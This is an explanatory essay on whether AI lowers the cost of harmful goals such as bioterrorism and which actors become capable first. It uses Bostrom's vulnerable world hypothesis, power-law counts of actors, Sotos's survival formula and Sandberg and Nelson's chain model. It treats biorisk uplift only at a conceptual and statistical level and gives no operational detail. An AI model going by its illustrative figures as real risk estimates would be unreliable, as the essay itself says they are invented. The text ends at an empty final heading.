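# How AI lowers the cost of harmful goals, and which actors become capable first

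## What it means for a harmful goal to become cheaper

Artificial intelligence reduces the time and money needed for many kinds of work. Someone who wants to translate a contract, debug a program or understand a chemistry lecture can now get help in seconds. A few years ago, they would have paid a professional or spent an afternoon searching. Most people use this help for ordinary purposes, but it may also save time and money for people who want to hurt others. Governments, AI companies and terrorism researchers therefore want to know who could use AI to do serious harm that they could not do before, and whether lone individuals, small groups, large organisations or states would gain that ability first.

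In *The PPOu Framework*, which presents a scheme for judging how likely people are to misuse an AI system, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) point out that fear of misuse already drives disputes over how freely companies should release their models, how strictly governments should regulate them, and whether development should stop. They add that it is often unclear whether people overestimate or underestimate the danger.

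### What a goal costs

The cost of a goal is the money, time, skill and helpers an actor needs to reach it, plus the actor's exposure. Exposure is the risk that somebody notices the project and stops it or punishes the people behind it.

A technology can make some parts of a goal much easier and leave others as hard as before, or even make them harder. Publishing is a harmless example. A person who wanted to publish a book in 1970 needed either a publisher or enough money to print several hundred copies. Print-on-demand services, which print a copy only after a customer orders it, have removed most of that expense, and layout software has replaced the typesetter. Writing the book may still take a year, and finding readers has probably become harder because publishing got cheaper for everyone else too. The risk of being identified has also changed. An eighteenth-century pamphleteer who attacked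 the king had to trust a printer, who could inform on him. A pamphleteer today can upload a file under a false name, although the company that hosts it keeps records. In film-making, digital cameras eliminated the expense of film stock, but a director who wants forty extras in a closed street still has to find forty people and persuade the city to close the street.

A technology can greatly lower the total cost of a project and still leave in place whatever was stopping most people. Actors can also trade one part of the cost for another, for example by spending money to hire skilled people or time to learn the skill themselves. Criminals have to give up more to hire help, because they cannot advertise the job and any helper might inform on them. A machine that takes over a helper's work therefore reduces both the skill they need and their risk of exposure, though some of that risk returns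 if the company that runs the machine is watching.

Skill should be divided further, into information and tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to pass on in writing. *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* (2011), a paper on how far terrorists could exploit life-science research, argues that technology depends on tacit knowledge, institutional memory and luck as well as on materials and information. The paper cites interviews with the scientists behind a well-known virology experiment that showed how slow and difficult the work was to repeat, even for virologists who knew the experimental system. Easier access to information would not have helped those virologists much. Only trials with real people can show whether an AI system can coach someone through the practical part.

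### Who can pay it

A goal's feasibility threshold is the level of resources above which an actor has a realistic chance of achieving it. Anyone above the threshold is a capable actor, whether or not they want to cause harm. Nearly all locksmiths, for example, are capable of burglary, but very few commit it. A threat actor is a person, group or state that might deliberately cause harm. The danger comes from threat actors who are also capable, and many are nowhere near the threshold.

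Actors come in four broad types. A lone individual has only their own savings, skills and spare time, but no accomplice who might inform on them. A small group has a few people who trust one another and can divide the work a little. An organised group has funds, a hierarchy and specialists, and it can survive the loss of a member. A state has tax revenue and laboratories, and its own police won't try to stop it.

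The history of biological weapons roughly follows that scale. *Building biosecurity for synthetic biology* (2020) begins with state programmes, first Imperial Japan's Unit 731 in the Second World War and then the post-war programmes of Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States. Two organisations, al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo (the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995), later took an interest in such weapons but had very limited success with them. The paper attributes this to the technology of the time, which is the sort of barrier that a fall in cost might remove.

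Insiders do not fit neatly on the scale, because they have access that money does not ordinarily buy, such as a key to the laboratory or an administrator's password. For some goals, one insider is above the threshold while a well-funded group of outsiders is below it. AI may do little for the insider, who already has access, or for the outsiders, if access is what they lack.

### What AI changes, and against what baseline

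A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that has learned the patterns of an enormous body of text and writes replies to whatever a user types. An agent is a language model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that works through a task of many steps without a person directing each one. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Requests to other models go to the developer's servers, where the developer can refuse them, record them or close the user's account. A language model mainly reduces the skill and time a harmful goal requires, and an agent can also replace some helpers. An open-weight model is usually somewhat weaker than the best models of the day, but it removes one source of exposure, the developer's oversight.

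Researchers define uplift as how much better people do at a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise have, usually the internet. The result can depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 people in 100 can do a task unaided, 40 can with a search engine and 45 can with a chatbot. The chatbot adds 40 successes compared with no tools, but only five compared with a search engine. The smaller figure is the one that matters for public safety, because anyone planning harm in the 2020s could use a search engine anyway. Goldstein and Sastry include the same comparison in their framework, where a system's usefulness to a bad actor depends partly on how much it improves on other methods, including human effort.

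AI can provide uplift even when the information is already online. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, told Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that there is a stark difference between typing a question and getting the information in one piece, and "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". Many people are bad at searching, so a fair test needs a comparison group that attempts the task with the internet, rather than an expert who confirms that the facts are on a website. The baseline also changes over time, because search engines now put AI-written answers above their links, and last year's open-weight models are among the tools that people "would otherwise have".

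Uplift also depends on the person's training. Novice uplift is the gain for people without training in the field, and expert uplift is the gain for people who already have it. One can rise without the other, since a system that explains the basics very well will help a student a lot without helping a professor. If a system fails at a task, testers cannot be sure it would also have failed with a better prompt or an extra tool. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. It makes low measured uplift weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

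### From a joke about IQ to "easy nukes"

The idea that destruction keeps getting easier is older than today's AI. Its best-known short form comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), an early writer on the dangers of AI, in a chapter for the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Yudkowsky's "Moore's Law of Mad Science" holds that "the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world drops by one point" every eighteen months. The name refers to the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The rate was a joke and not based on data. Yudkowsky was concerned with careless AI builders rather than malicious ones, and argued that faster computers reduce the understanding a person needs to build a powerful AI without making it any easier to build a safe one.

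People soon read Yudkowsky's joke more broadly, and some objected. When it came up on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security (2015), one reader answered that resourcefulness mattered more than IQ, because the internet might well supply enough information for a nuclear bomb but not the materials. Another thought that specialists could package the hard parts, as they already do in the market for malicious software, so that the buyer would only have to see how the parts fit together. On that view, the real limits are money, the talented people a person can call on, and the risk that one of them turns informer. These blog comments prove nothing, but together they cover most of the parts of a cost, which the joke reduces to a single number.

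In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back once it is drawn.

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Making a bomb from the idea proved very hard, because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both difficult and expensive to produce. In his "easy nukes" thought experiment, Bostrom asks what would have happened if physics had allowed people to make one from a battery, a piece of glass and a metal object.

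In Bostrom's thought experiment, Szilard sees the danger and wants to keep the discovery secret. To stop colleagues from publishing he must tell them why, which spreads the secret, but if he keeps quiet they will publish. Suppose he gets through to President Roosevelt and the government closes every physics department. The idle physicists try to guess the reason for the ban. Some guess right and tell their friends, a disgruntled employee at a government laboratory lets something slip, and scientists abroad make the discovery themselves. The government can try to confiscate the ingredients, but glass and metal are everywhere. People start blowing up cities for ransom, for revenge, or to see what would happen. Even in Bostrom's optimistic ending, cities are abandoned, nobody uses electricity, and police raid private homes.

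That world differs from the real one only in cost, and its people are no worse. In the real world, nine states have nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no non-state actor has ever had one. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, puts the cost of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort to build the bomb, at more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. The energy in the explosion accounts for almost none of that. Nielsen estimates that a kilotonne of explosive energy would cost around $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices, and one later American bomb cost only about $8,000 per kilotonne. The upfront cost of the special material and the industry that produces it keeps other actors from building a bomb.

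Bostrom's formal claim is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, the world has no reliable way to solve global problems collectively, and people's motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

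How easy a harmful goal can become before it threatens civilisation depends on how much damage each attack does. Bostrom compares a few cases. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one bulky, fairly small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, though groups like Aum Shinrikyo would become much more dangerous. If the same team could make a biological agent able to kill billions in the same time, civilisation would probably last only a few years. If one person could make a hydrogen bomb in an afternoon, there would be so many attackers that together they could end civilisation, even if none could do it alone. For illustration, if ten million people could each destroy a city and one in a hundred thousand of them did, a hundred cities would be destroyed.

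The thought experiment doesn't show that a black ball exists. Bostrom leaves that open, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that his hypothesis is false. Nielsen describes a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis that technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even under the default condition. He sees a range of positions between the two. Intuition is a poor guide to which is right. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, a senior American commander with long experience of naval weapons, said that the atomic bomb would never go off, and claimed to speak as an expert in explosives. The thought experiment does show that the world has been safe so far partly because mass destruction is difficult and expensive, and that good character and good policing might not have been enough otherwise.

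### The argument in premises

Applied to AI, the worry comes down to a short argument:

1. AI lowers the cost of harmful goals.
2. When the cost of a harmful goal falls, more actors become capable of reaching it.
3. Some of those capable actors intend harm and will attempt it.
4. So harm rises.

It sounds close to self-evident, yet it can break at every line.

If the main obstacle to a harmful goal is materials or tacit knowledge rather than information, an AI that explains things well does little to lower the total cost. The claim that AI lowers the cost therefore has to be established for each goal separately. It may well be true of fraud and false of something that needs a laboratory.

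The second premise fails if no actor is just below the threshold. A goal whose cost falls from ten billion dollars to one billion is still out of reach for every private person except a few billionaires. The effect of a lower cost also depends on what else an actor could do with the same resources. *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* suggests that low-tech methods may be especially attractive to terrorists, and making a sophisticated method cheaper changes little for people who already prefer a crude one.

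Intent is harder to estimate. Goldstein and Sastry note that the likelihood of misuse depends on actors' skills, resources and intentions as well as on the model, and that all of these are difficult to ascertain. Bostrom assumes that any randomly chosen person has a small but appreciable chance of wanting mass destruction. This is plausible for a population of billions, but it gives no figure for the intent rate, the share of capable actors who attempt the harm in a given year. That rate may also change as more actors become capable. If the number of capable actors rises from 1,000 to 10,000 and the intent rate stays the same, attempts go up by a factor of 10. If the 9,000 newcomers make attempts at a tenth of the old rate, attempts go up by a factor of only 1.9. If the newcomers are angrier or less stable than the trained professionals who came first, and so make attempts at a higher rate,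 attempts go up by more than a factor of 10.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that defences improve more slowly than attacks. One of Schneier's readers objected in 2015 that most of the tools that multiply a person's power are held by people who clean up messes. Nielsen gives a reason to take this objection seriously. Whether a pathogen can cause a pandemic depends on the immune systems it meets as well as its own biology, so releasing the same pathogen can be catastrophic in one population and minor in another. Vaccines, software patches and police work all change the resources an attacker needs, and AI can make these defences cheaper too.

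## How many more actors a fall in cost lets in

The second premise of that argument is that a lower cost increases the number of capable actors, but it doesn't specify by how much. A tenfold fall in cost might add no actors, or it might multiply their number by ten or a thousand, depending on how many people and groups have resources between the new threshold and the old one.

### Counting the actors above a threshold

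Suppose each actor's resources can be measured as a single sum of money, and a goal's feasibility threshold is c dollars. The capable actors are those with at least c. In 1897 the economist Vilfredo Pareto proposed that incomes and fortunes follow a power law, in which the number of people with at least c is proportional to c^(−a). The exponent a measures how quickly that number falls as c rises. If a is 1, a tenth of the people with at least $1 million also have at least $10 million, and if a is 2, a hundredth do.

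By the same rule, when the threshold drops from c to c/10, the number of capable actors grows by a factor of 10^a. As a hypothetical example, if 1,000 actors can afford a goal that costs $10 million and the cost falls to $1 million, the number of capable actors rises to 10,000 if a is 1, or to about 32,000 if a is 1.5.

But AI is unlikely to cut every part of a cost equally. If skilled labour makes up half of the $10 million and AI makes that labour ten times cheaper, the total falls to $5.5 million. The number of capable actors then rises to about 1,800 at a = 1, or about 2,450 at a = 1.5, compared with 10,000 or 32,000 if the whole cost fell tenfold.

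Most of the actors above the new threshold are only just above it. At a = 1, half of them have less than twice the threshold and nine-tenths have less than ten times. At a = 1.5, those shares are about 65 and 97 per cent. An actor with less than twice the threshold can pay for the project once, if nothing goes wrong. At a = 1.5, the 1,000 actors who could already afford the goal at $10 million make up only 3 per cent of the capable actors after the fall, but they hold about 32 per cent of the group's combined resources. If actors make attempts in proportion to their money, these 1,000 would still make nearly a third of the attempts.

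The published estimates of a come from personal wealth and income, which are at best a stand-in for the budgets of groups. *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe* (Shovelain and Turchin, 2018), an unfinished draft on how risk grows as technology gets cheaper, uses 1.59 for the United States. At that value, halving a price triples the number of people who can pay it, and a tenfold fall multiplies the number by 39. *Exponential and power-law probability distributions of wealth and income* (Drăgulescu and Yakovenko, 2001) reports an exponent of 1.9 for British fortunes above £100,000, based on 1996 data from the tax agency, which would make the factor for a tenfold fall 79. *Do wealth distributions follow power laws?* (Brzezinski, 2013) uses the lists of very rich people that *Forbes* and other business magazines publish. Its averages correspond to an a of about 1.5 for the world's richest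 people and about 0.9 for Russia's, which give factors of 32 and 8.

Brzezinski also tested whether the lists followed a power law at all. Only about 35 per cent of the 57 data sets were consistent with one, and even in those the tests could not distinguish a power law from a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of wealth follows a bell curve. The log-normal has a thinner tail, so extreme fortunes are rarer.

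With a power law, every tenfold fall in cost multiplies the number of capable actors by the same factor, while with a log-normal distribution the factor starts large and shrinks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the typical actor has $10,000 and about two-thirds of actors have between $1,000 and $100,000. A fall in cost from $100 million to $10 million then multiplies the number of capable actors by 43, and the next three tenfold falls multiply it by 17, 7 and 3.

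Real wealth data show the same slowing. Drăgulescu and Yakovenko found that British wealth below £100,000 followed an exponential curve, which has no long tail. On their fitted curves, a fall in price from £1 million to £100,000 lets in 79 times as many people. A further fall to £10,000 multiplies the number by about 4.5, and a fall from there to £1,000 adds only 16 per cent, because by then nearly everyone can pay. Most of the people let in can therefore pay while the goal is still expensive for an ordinary household.

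These estimates count people who could pay, but money does not remove every barrier. Experts who discussed ransomware for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) thought the hardest barrier for a newcomer was getting a criminal gang to accept them, which AI does not change.

### From a count of actors to a lifespan

Two papers on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has found signs of other civilisations in so large a universe, extend this reasoning to the end of whole civilisations. In one, *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013), the mathematician Joshua Cooper argued that any community of organisms that reaches its space-faring age will almost immediately use the computers that build its rockets to reverse-engineer its own genetic chemistry. Individuals then become able to end the civilisation, and sooner or later one of them uses that knowledge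 to design a pathogen that kills everyone.

Sotos (2019), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, put a similar idea into a formula with two quantities. E is the number of actors able to end civilisation, and P is the probability that any one of them triggers the catastrophe in a given year. The formula follows in a few steps:

1. One actor gets through a year without triggering the catastrophe with probability 1 − P.
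2. If the actors are independent, all E of them do so with probability (1 − P)^E.
3. Civilisation therefore survives y years with probability (1 − P)^(Ey).
4. Setting that equal to one half gives the median survival time, which for small P is about 0.69/(EP) years.

The average lifetime is just under 1/(EP), which is longer than the median because some lucky civilisations last a very long time. The risk depends only on the product of E and P. A thousand actors with a one-in-a-million chance each are as dangerous as a million actors with a one-in-a-billion chance each. Halving the number of capable actors therefore helps as much as halving the chance that each one acts.

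To estimate E, Sotos searched PubMed, the American database of biomedical research, and counted about 180,000 people who had published on genetic techniques. If P is one in ten million, the median survival time is about 39 years and the chance of a catastrophe within a century is 83 per cent. If P is one in a billion, the median is about 3,900 years and the chance within a century is under 2 per cent. The two results differ only because of the hundredfold change in P, which, unlike E, is not based on data.

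Sotos offers the model as a solution to the Fermi paradox. Since half of the surviving civilisations die in each median period, only about one in 10^24 lasts for 80 of them, so hardly any would survive long enough to colonise other stars. Cooper's scenario is even harsher if everybody becomes capable, because with eight billion capable people, a median lifespan of even one century would require P to be below about one in a trillion.

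### How well the assumptions hold

P has to cover both the chance that an actor attempts an attack and the chance that the attack succeeds. Someone who sets P by estimating how many geneticists might turn murderous is assuming that every attempt works, but a project with many steps can fail at any of them. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* gives an idea of how much this could matter, using earlier estimates that a biological or chemical terrorist attack that kills ten times as many people is about three times rarer. If that pattern held all the way up, about one attack in 70,000 would kill more than five billion people. If an actor's yearly chance of attempting an attack is one in ten million, and only one attack in 70,000 ends civilisation, the median rises from 39 years to about 2.7 million.

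That figure is no more reliable than the 39 years. The paper calls the method a naive extrapolation, and it extends a pattern from comparatively small attacks across many orders of magnitude. A technology that made very large attacks easier would break the pattern. Still, the two results show that the formula is of little use without separate estimates of attempts and successes. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* tries to go further for one kind of attack by converting tests of AI capability into a forecast of yearly deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers.

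The formula also treats actors as independent, but scientists work in teams. If the 180,000 authors belonged to teams of ten, and nobody could act without the whole team, there would be only 18,000 separate sources of risk. With P at one in ten million for each team, the median would be about 390 years. Imitation raises the risk, because one attack can inspire others. Several attacks may also do together what none could do alone. *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), a paper from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, warns that the simultaneous release of many pandemic viruses could threaten the stability of civilisation. Sotos's model leaves out such combinations, since each trigger either ends civilisation or does nothing. It also leaves out smaller disasters that make the larger one less likely. Shovelain and Turchin suggest that a catastrophe short of extinction might come first and halt the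 technological progress that was creating the danger.

Publishing is a rough measure of capability. The count of authors is uncertain because, as *Author Name Disambiguation for PubMed* explains, one author may appear in the database under several names and several authors may share a name. Deciding who belongs in the count is a much larger problem. It includes a statistician who analysed the data for a genetics paper but leaves out a skilled technician at a company that publishes nothing. More importantly, using a genetic technique in published research is far from being able to end civilisation with it, so the count may be better read as the number of people who would start with some of the necessary training.

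GCSP's paper used a different method and reached a lower figure, forecasting in November 2022 that within a decade "tens of thousands of skilled individuals" would have access to the information they needed to cause new pandemics single-handedly. With E at 30,000 and P at one in ten million, the median would be about 230 years instead of 39. But the forecast is about starting a pandemic, which might not end civilisation, and it counts people who can get the information, some of whom may lack the tacit knowledge to use it.

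### When the number of actors grows

If costs are falling, assuming that E stays constant makes the model understate the risk. Shovelain and Turchin call this assumption unfounded, because technological civilisations tend to develop quickly. In their own model, the price of dangerous equipment falls exponentially, so the number of actors who can afford it rises exponentially. Within a few doublings, a catastrophe goes from very unlikely to almost certain, over a period they call a "dangerous decade".

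Their arithmetic exaggerates the speed, because it assumes that everyone capable in the final year was capable from the start. The table below counts actors only once they become capable. It starts with Sotos's 180,000 actors and gives the median survival time in years. The growth rates are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Yearly chance per actor (P) | E constant | E doubles every 10 years | E doubles every 2 years |
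|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 39 | 19 | 8 |
| 1 in 100 million | 390 | 48 | 14 |
| 1 in a billion | 3,900 | 81 | 21 |

Growth in E shortens the median wait most where the wait would otherwise be longest. At one in a billion, a two-year doubling time cuts it from 3,900 years to 21. But by then there would be about 240 million capable actors, which is hard to believe for anything that needs a laboratory. Growth also slows in the wealth data, because the number of people who can afford something rises more slowly once most people can already afford it. E could therefore plausibly rise exponentially for a time, but it has to level off.

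P may also change with the newcomers' intent rate and with better defences. If P halved each time E doubled, the risk would stay the same.

### Unequal actors and unknown odds

The formula uses the same P for every actor, though most geneticists would never consider mass murder and a few people might. For the same average P, this variation slightly shortens civilisation's survival. If two actors each have a 10 per cent chance of triggering a catastrophe this year, civilisation survives with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. If one has a 20 per cent chance and the other none, the probability is 80 per cent. The difference is the 1 per cent chance that both of the equal actors trigger a catastrophe in the same year, when the second adds nothing to the harm.

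Among thousands of actors with tiny probabilities, such overlaps almost never happen, so the effect is very small. The model assigns a risk of one in ten million to each of 180,000 authors. If one person carried all of that risk instead, the median would fall by only about four months. How the risk is spread matters far more for prevention, because a government could watch a few hundred dangerous people much more easily than 180,000 scientists, provided it could tell who the dangerous people were.

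Uncertainty about a P that all the actors share has the opposite effect, and a much larger one. Suppose P is equally likely to be 1 in a billion or 199 in a billion, which gives an average of one in ten million. If P were known to be one in ten million, civilisation would have a 17 per cent chance of lasting a century. But its chance is 98 per cent if P is the lower value and 3 per cent if P is the higher one, or about 50 per cent overall. Nearly doubling P from the average lowers the chance of survival by only 14 percentage points, because that chance was already low, while reducing P to 1 in a billion raises it by 81.

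Ord (2023) gives the general mathematics in *The Lindy Effect*. The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have lasted a long time to last longer still. Ord shows that it can arise even when the risk per year never changes, as long as nobody knows how large the risk is, because each year of survival is evidence against the higher values. In the example above, fifty years without a catastrophe would reduce the probability of the bad case from 50 per cent to about 14 per cent, even though the risk itself would not have changed.

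The effect grows with time. If P were equally likely to take any value from zero to two in ten million, civilisation would have about a 1 in 36 chance of lasting a thousand years. If P were known to be one in ten million, the chance would be about 1 in 66 million.

These long survival times depend on the yearly risk staying constant or growing fairly slowly. Ord finds that the Lindy effect disappears when the risk grows exponentially, as it would if the number of capable actors kept doubling and P stayed the same. In the table, when E doubles every two years, making P a hundred times smaller delays the median catastrophe by only 13 years.

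## Why projects with many steps favour strong actors

Most large projects, harmful or not, require several separate steps that must all succeed, and a strong actor is better at nearly all of them. A first-time restaurateur has to borrow money, find premises, hire a cook and pass a hygiene inspection, and the restaurant can't open if any of these fails. A company that has already opened fifty restaurants rarely fails at any of them. Sotos's formula leaves out this advantage by giving every capable actor the same yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, so a state laboratory with a thousand staff counts the same as one graduate student.

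### The chain model

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, used this idea to ask whether the many actors with few resources or the handful with vast resources pose the greater biological risk. In their model, an actor begins with the intent to cause harm and must pass N steps before any harm occurs. The actor's power, x, is roughly its resources, and s(x) is its chance of passing any one step. This chance follows an S-shaped curve that is close to zero for the weakest actors, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near one as power increases.

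If the steps are independent, so that success at one does not change the odds at the next, an actor's chance of passing all N of them is s(x)^N. An actor who passes each step half the time will finish a six-step project less than 2 per cent of the time. To have an even chance of finishing, the actor would need to pass each step about 89 per cent of the time.

Power in the model follows a power law, as wealth does in the data, so n(x), the number of actors with roughly power x, falls quickly as x rises. The expected number of successes among those actors is n(x) × s(x)^N. As x rises, n(x) shrinks and s(x)^N grows, so whether their product rises or falls depends on N.

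Suppose the power law has an exponent of 1.5, so that actors with ten times the power are about 32 times rarer, and suppose that ten times the power doubles the chance of passing each step. Over five steps, the stronger actors are then 32 times more likely to finish, which almost exactly offsets their rarity. With six steps they produce about twice as many successes as the weaker actors, and with four steps about half as many. The doubling has to stop as the chance of passing a step nears one. After that, extra power barely improves the chance of finishing, while stronger actors are still rarer, so the likeliest perpetrator is strong enough to pass most steps but need not be the strongest actor in the world.

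Sandberg and Nelson found that if a biological event occurred, a powerful actor would probably be responsible, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, however, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source.

A simpler example with two kinds of actor shows how quickly the advantage of strong actors grows with the number of steps. A million weak actors each pass any given step with probability 0.1, and ten strong actors each pass it with probability 0.9. Every actor attempts the project once.

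| Number of steps | Expected successes, weak actors | Expected successes, strong actors | Strong actors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 6.6 | 6% |
| 5 | 10 | 5.9 | 37% |
| 6 | 1.0 | 5.3 | 84% |
| 7 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 98% |

Removing one step multiplies the weak actors' successes by ten but the strong actors' by only 1.1, because strong actors would nearly always have passed that step anyway. Cutting the project from six steps to five raises total successes from about 6 to about 16, and most of the perpetrators are then weak actors rather than strong ones. Removing one more step raises the total to 107.

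The example assumes that everybody tries, which is false. If only one in ten strong actors tried while all the weak ones did, the strong actors' successes at six steps would fall to about 0.5, and the weak actors would already be ahead. A tenfold difference in the share of actors who try moves the crossover by about one step.

### When one step is much harder than the rest

Real steps differ in difficulty, and Sandberg and Nelson found that the hardest step in such a chain is the main limit on actors. Suppose one step in the five-step project is so hard that only one weak actor in 10,000 can pass it, while strong actors still pass it nine times in ten. The weak actors' expected successes fall from 10 to 0.01, while the strong actors' stay at 5.9. There is then about a one per cent chance that any of the million weak actors succeeds.

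If an AI system doubles the weak actors' chance of completing one of the four ordinary steps, their expected successes rise from 0.01 to 0.02. If it makes that step certain, the figure rises to 0.1. But if it makes the hardest step no harder than the others, expected successes return to 10, a thousand times the number without AI help.

Help matters most at the steps with the most room for improvement. Doubling the chance of passing any step doubles the chance of completing the project. But if people pass a step nine times in ten, their success rate can rise by at most a ninth, while a step that one person in 10,000 passes can improve up to 10,000-fold. Even impressive help with something most people could already do therefore adds little, and a tester who measures only that help may record a large score on a step that hardly affects the outcome.

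This lesson has a limit, because the weak actors in the example fail each of the four ordinary steps nine times in ten. A system that guaranteed success on all four would raise their expected successes from 0.01 to 100 without making the hardest step any easier. If they already passed each of those steps nine times in ten, the same system would raise the total by only about half. So a single very hard step protects best when the others are already easy. When several steps are moderately hard, broad help can matter as much as a breakthrough on the hardest one.

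### Small gains at every step

Modest help at every step also compounds quickly. In the six-step example, raising the weak actors' chance at each step from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies their successes by 64, which puts them far ahead of the strong actors. The strong actors have much less to gain, since even perfect help would only raise their successes from 5.3 to 10.

In *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, Walsh (2024) applied this multiplication to data from a trial in which OpenAI asked 100 people to write answers to five planning tasks. Half had a chatbot and the internet, and half had only the internet. Experts marked each answer for accuracy from 0 to 10. Walsh treated the marks as probabilities of success, drew one for each of five steps, multiplied them, and repeated this 10,000 times. Assuming a successful attack would kill 100,000 people, the expected number of deaths was 500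 without the chatbot and 1,700 with it.

That 3.4-fold increase requires the chance of success at a typical step to rise only from about 35 to about 44 per cent. These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not an estimate of real risk. OpenAI's trial found no statistically significant difference between the groups, and Walsh points out that developing a plan and executing it are distinct abilities. An answer that scores five out of ten does not mean the step would work half the time, because the step may never work if the missing half contains something essential.

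AI could also remove a step, by doing the task itself or making it unnecessary. Walsh judged in June 2024 that the tools could not yet do this reliably, and so gave both versions of the scenario the same steps. That judgement predates today's agents and would have to be checked again for each kind of project.

### Whether the steps are independent

The calculations so far multiply probabilities as if the steps were independent. Walsh warns that the parts of a risk estimate are not independent, and that a chain of steps can oversimplify how people misuse biology. A choice that makes one step harder may also increase the damage, and greater damage may bring a stronger public-health response that limits the harm.

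People's abilities are also correlated. A restaurateur who is good at raising money is probably organised enough to prepare for the inspection too. Suppose that one in a hundred of the million weak actors is unusually able and passes each step half the time, while the rest do slightly worse than before, so that the average is still 0.1. The expected number of successes over six steps then rises from one to about 157, and the able minority accounts for nearly all of them. The average chance of passing a step can therefore badly understate how many members of a large group will succeed.

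This means that budget alone is a poor measure of power. The able minority and insiders with access are strong actors for this purpose, even if they have little money. None of this quite contradicts Sandberg and Nelson, whose model already lets power vary from one actor to another.

Being able to retry a failed step helps weak actors more than strong ones. A restaurateur who fails the inspection, for example, can clean the kitchen and invite the inspector back. If the weak actors can try each step three times, their chance of passing it rises from 10 to 27 per cent, and their expected successes over six steps rise from 1 to nearly 400. The strong actors' expected successes rise from 5.3 to 9.9. Having three alternative ways to pass a step has the same effect as three tries, if each way works one time in ten. Someone who buys a restaurant that is already open skips most of the steps.

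Other connections between steps put weak actors at a disadvantage. Every extra try costs money, takes time and gives somebody another chance to notice. An actor who spends most of a small budget on the second step has little left for the fifth, and an arrest ends the whole project even if the earlier steps succeeded. Retrying is therefore easiest for actors who have money to spare and nobody to hide from, which fits a state better than a lone individual.

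The order of events can also be uncertain. The National Academies' *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, a review of an official American assessment from 2006, points out that events may occur in parallel or at unknown times. A single sequence of steps does not describe such cases accurately. The review also describes bioengineering as now available to small terrorist groups and even to "deranged individuals". In the chain model, that availability would make some steps easier, but those actors might still be unable to finish the rest.

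### Montague's response

In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, a direct reply to the chain model, the biosecurity researcher Michael Montague (2023) summarises Sandberg and Nelson as arguing that weak actors together represent most of the danger, though each is a small threat. But in their abstract, Sandberg and Nelson conclude nearly the opposite, that a powerful actor is the likely perpetrator and weak actors become the more likely perpetrators only when the chain gets shorter.

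Montague argues that, for the most extreme kind of biological threat, one step is tens of thousands, or even tens of millions, of times harder than the steps before it. In Montague's view, analysts overlooked this step because the earlier ones used to be so difficult that few people thought about what came after. The developer of such a threat would also have to repeat the step after every change to the design, and could not save time by running the repetitions in parallel, since each depends on the results of the last.

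Montague also claims that AI does not make this step easier, because the obstacle is a lack of real-world data, which neither cleverness nor computing power can replace. Montague compares this to the equation Y = X + 7, where no amount of mathematical skill will find Y for someone who doesn't know X.

If this is right, only a well-resourced actor intent on harm could succeed. Lone individuals and very small organisations lack the means, while states, in Montague's view, mostly avoid biological weapons because they have easier ways to make war. That leaves organisations large enough to pay for the work and small enough to escape attention. Montague's examples are Aum Shinrikyo and Rajneeshpuram, a religious commune in Oregon whose members deliberately caused food poisoning in 1984. Both show that such organisations may want to use biology as a weapon, but neither came close to the kind of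 threat the argument concerns, so they are not evidence that an organisation of that size could get past the step.

This argument is a special case of the chain model's finding about unequal steps, and it makes strong actors even more prominent. But the enormous ratios are Montague's judgement, not measurements, and the paper starts from the absence of empirical data. A step that hard may also stop strong actors. In the five-step example, if strong actors passed the hardest step only one time in a hundred, their expected successes would drop from 5.9 to 0.07, and probably nobody would succeed.

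If one step provides most of the world's protection, the world also depends heavily on that step staying hard. If Montague is wrong about how AI affects that step, progress on the earlier steps will already have removed much of the other protection.

Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes an article by Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Nelson and Hersman welcome AI companies' attention to pandemics but object that concentrating on a "lone wolf" attacker leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". Their objection fits the chain model, in which a project that still has many steps is dangerous mainly when a strong actor attempts it.

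### Studying the whole chain

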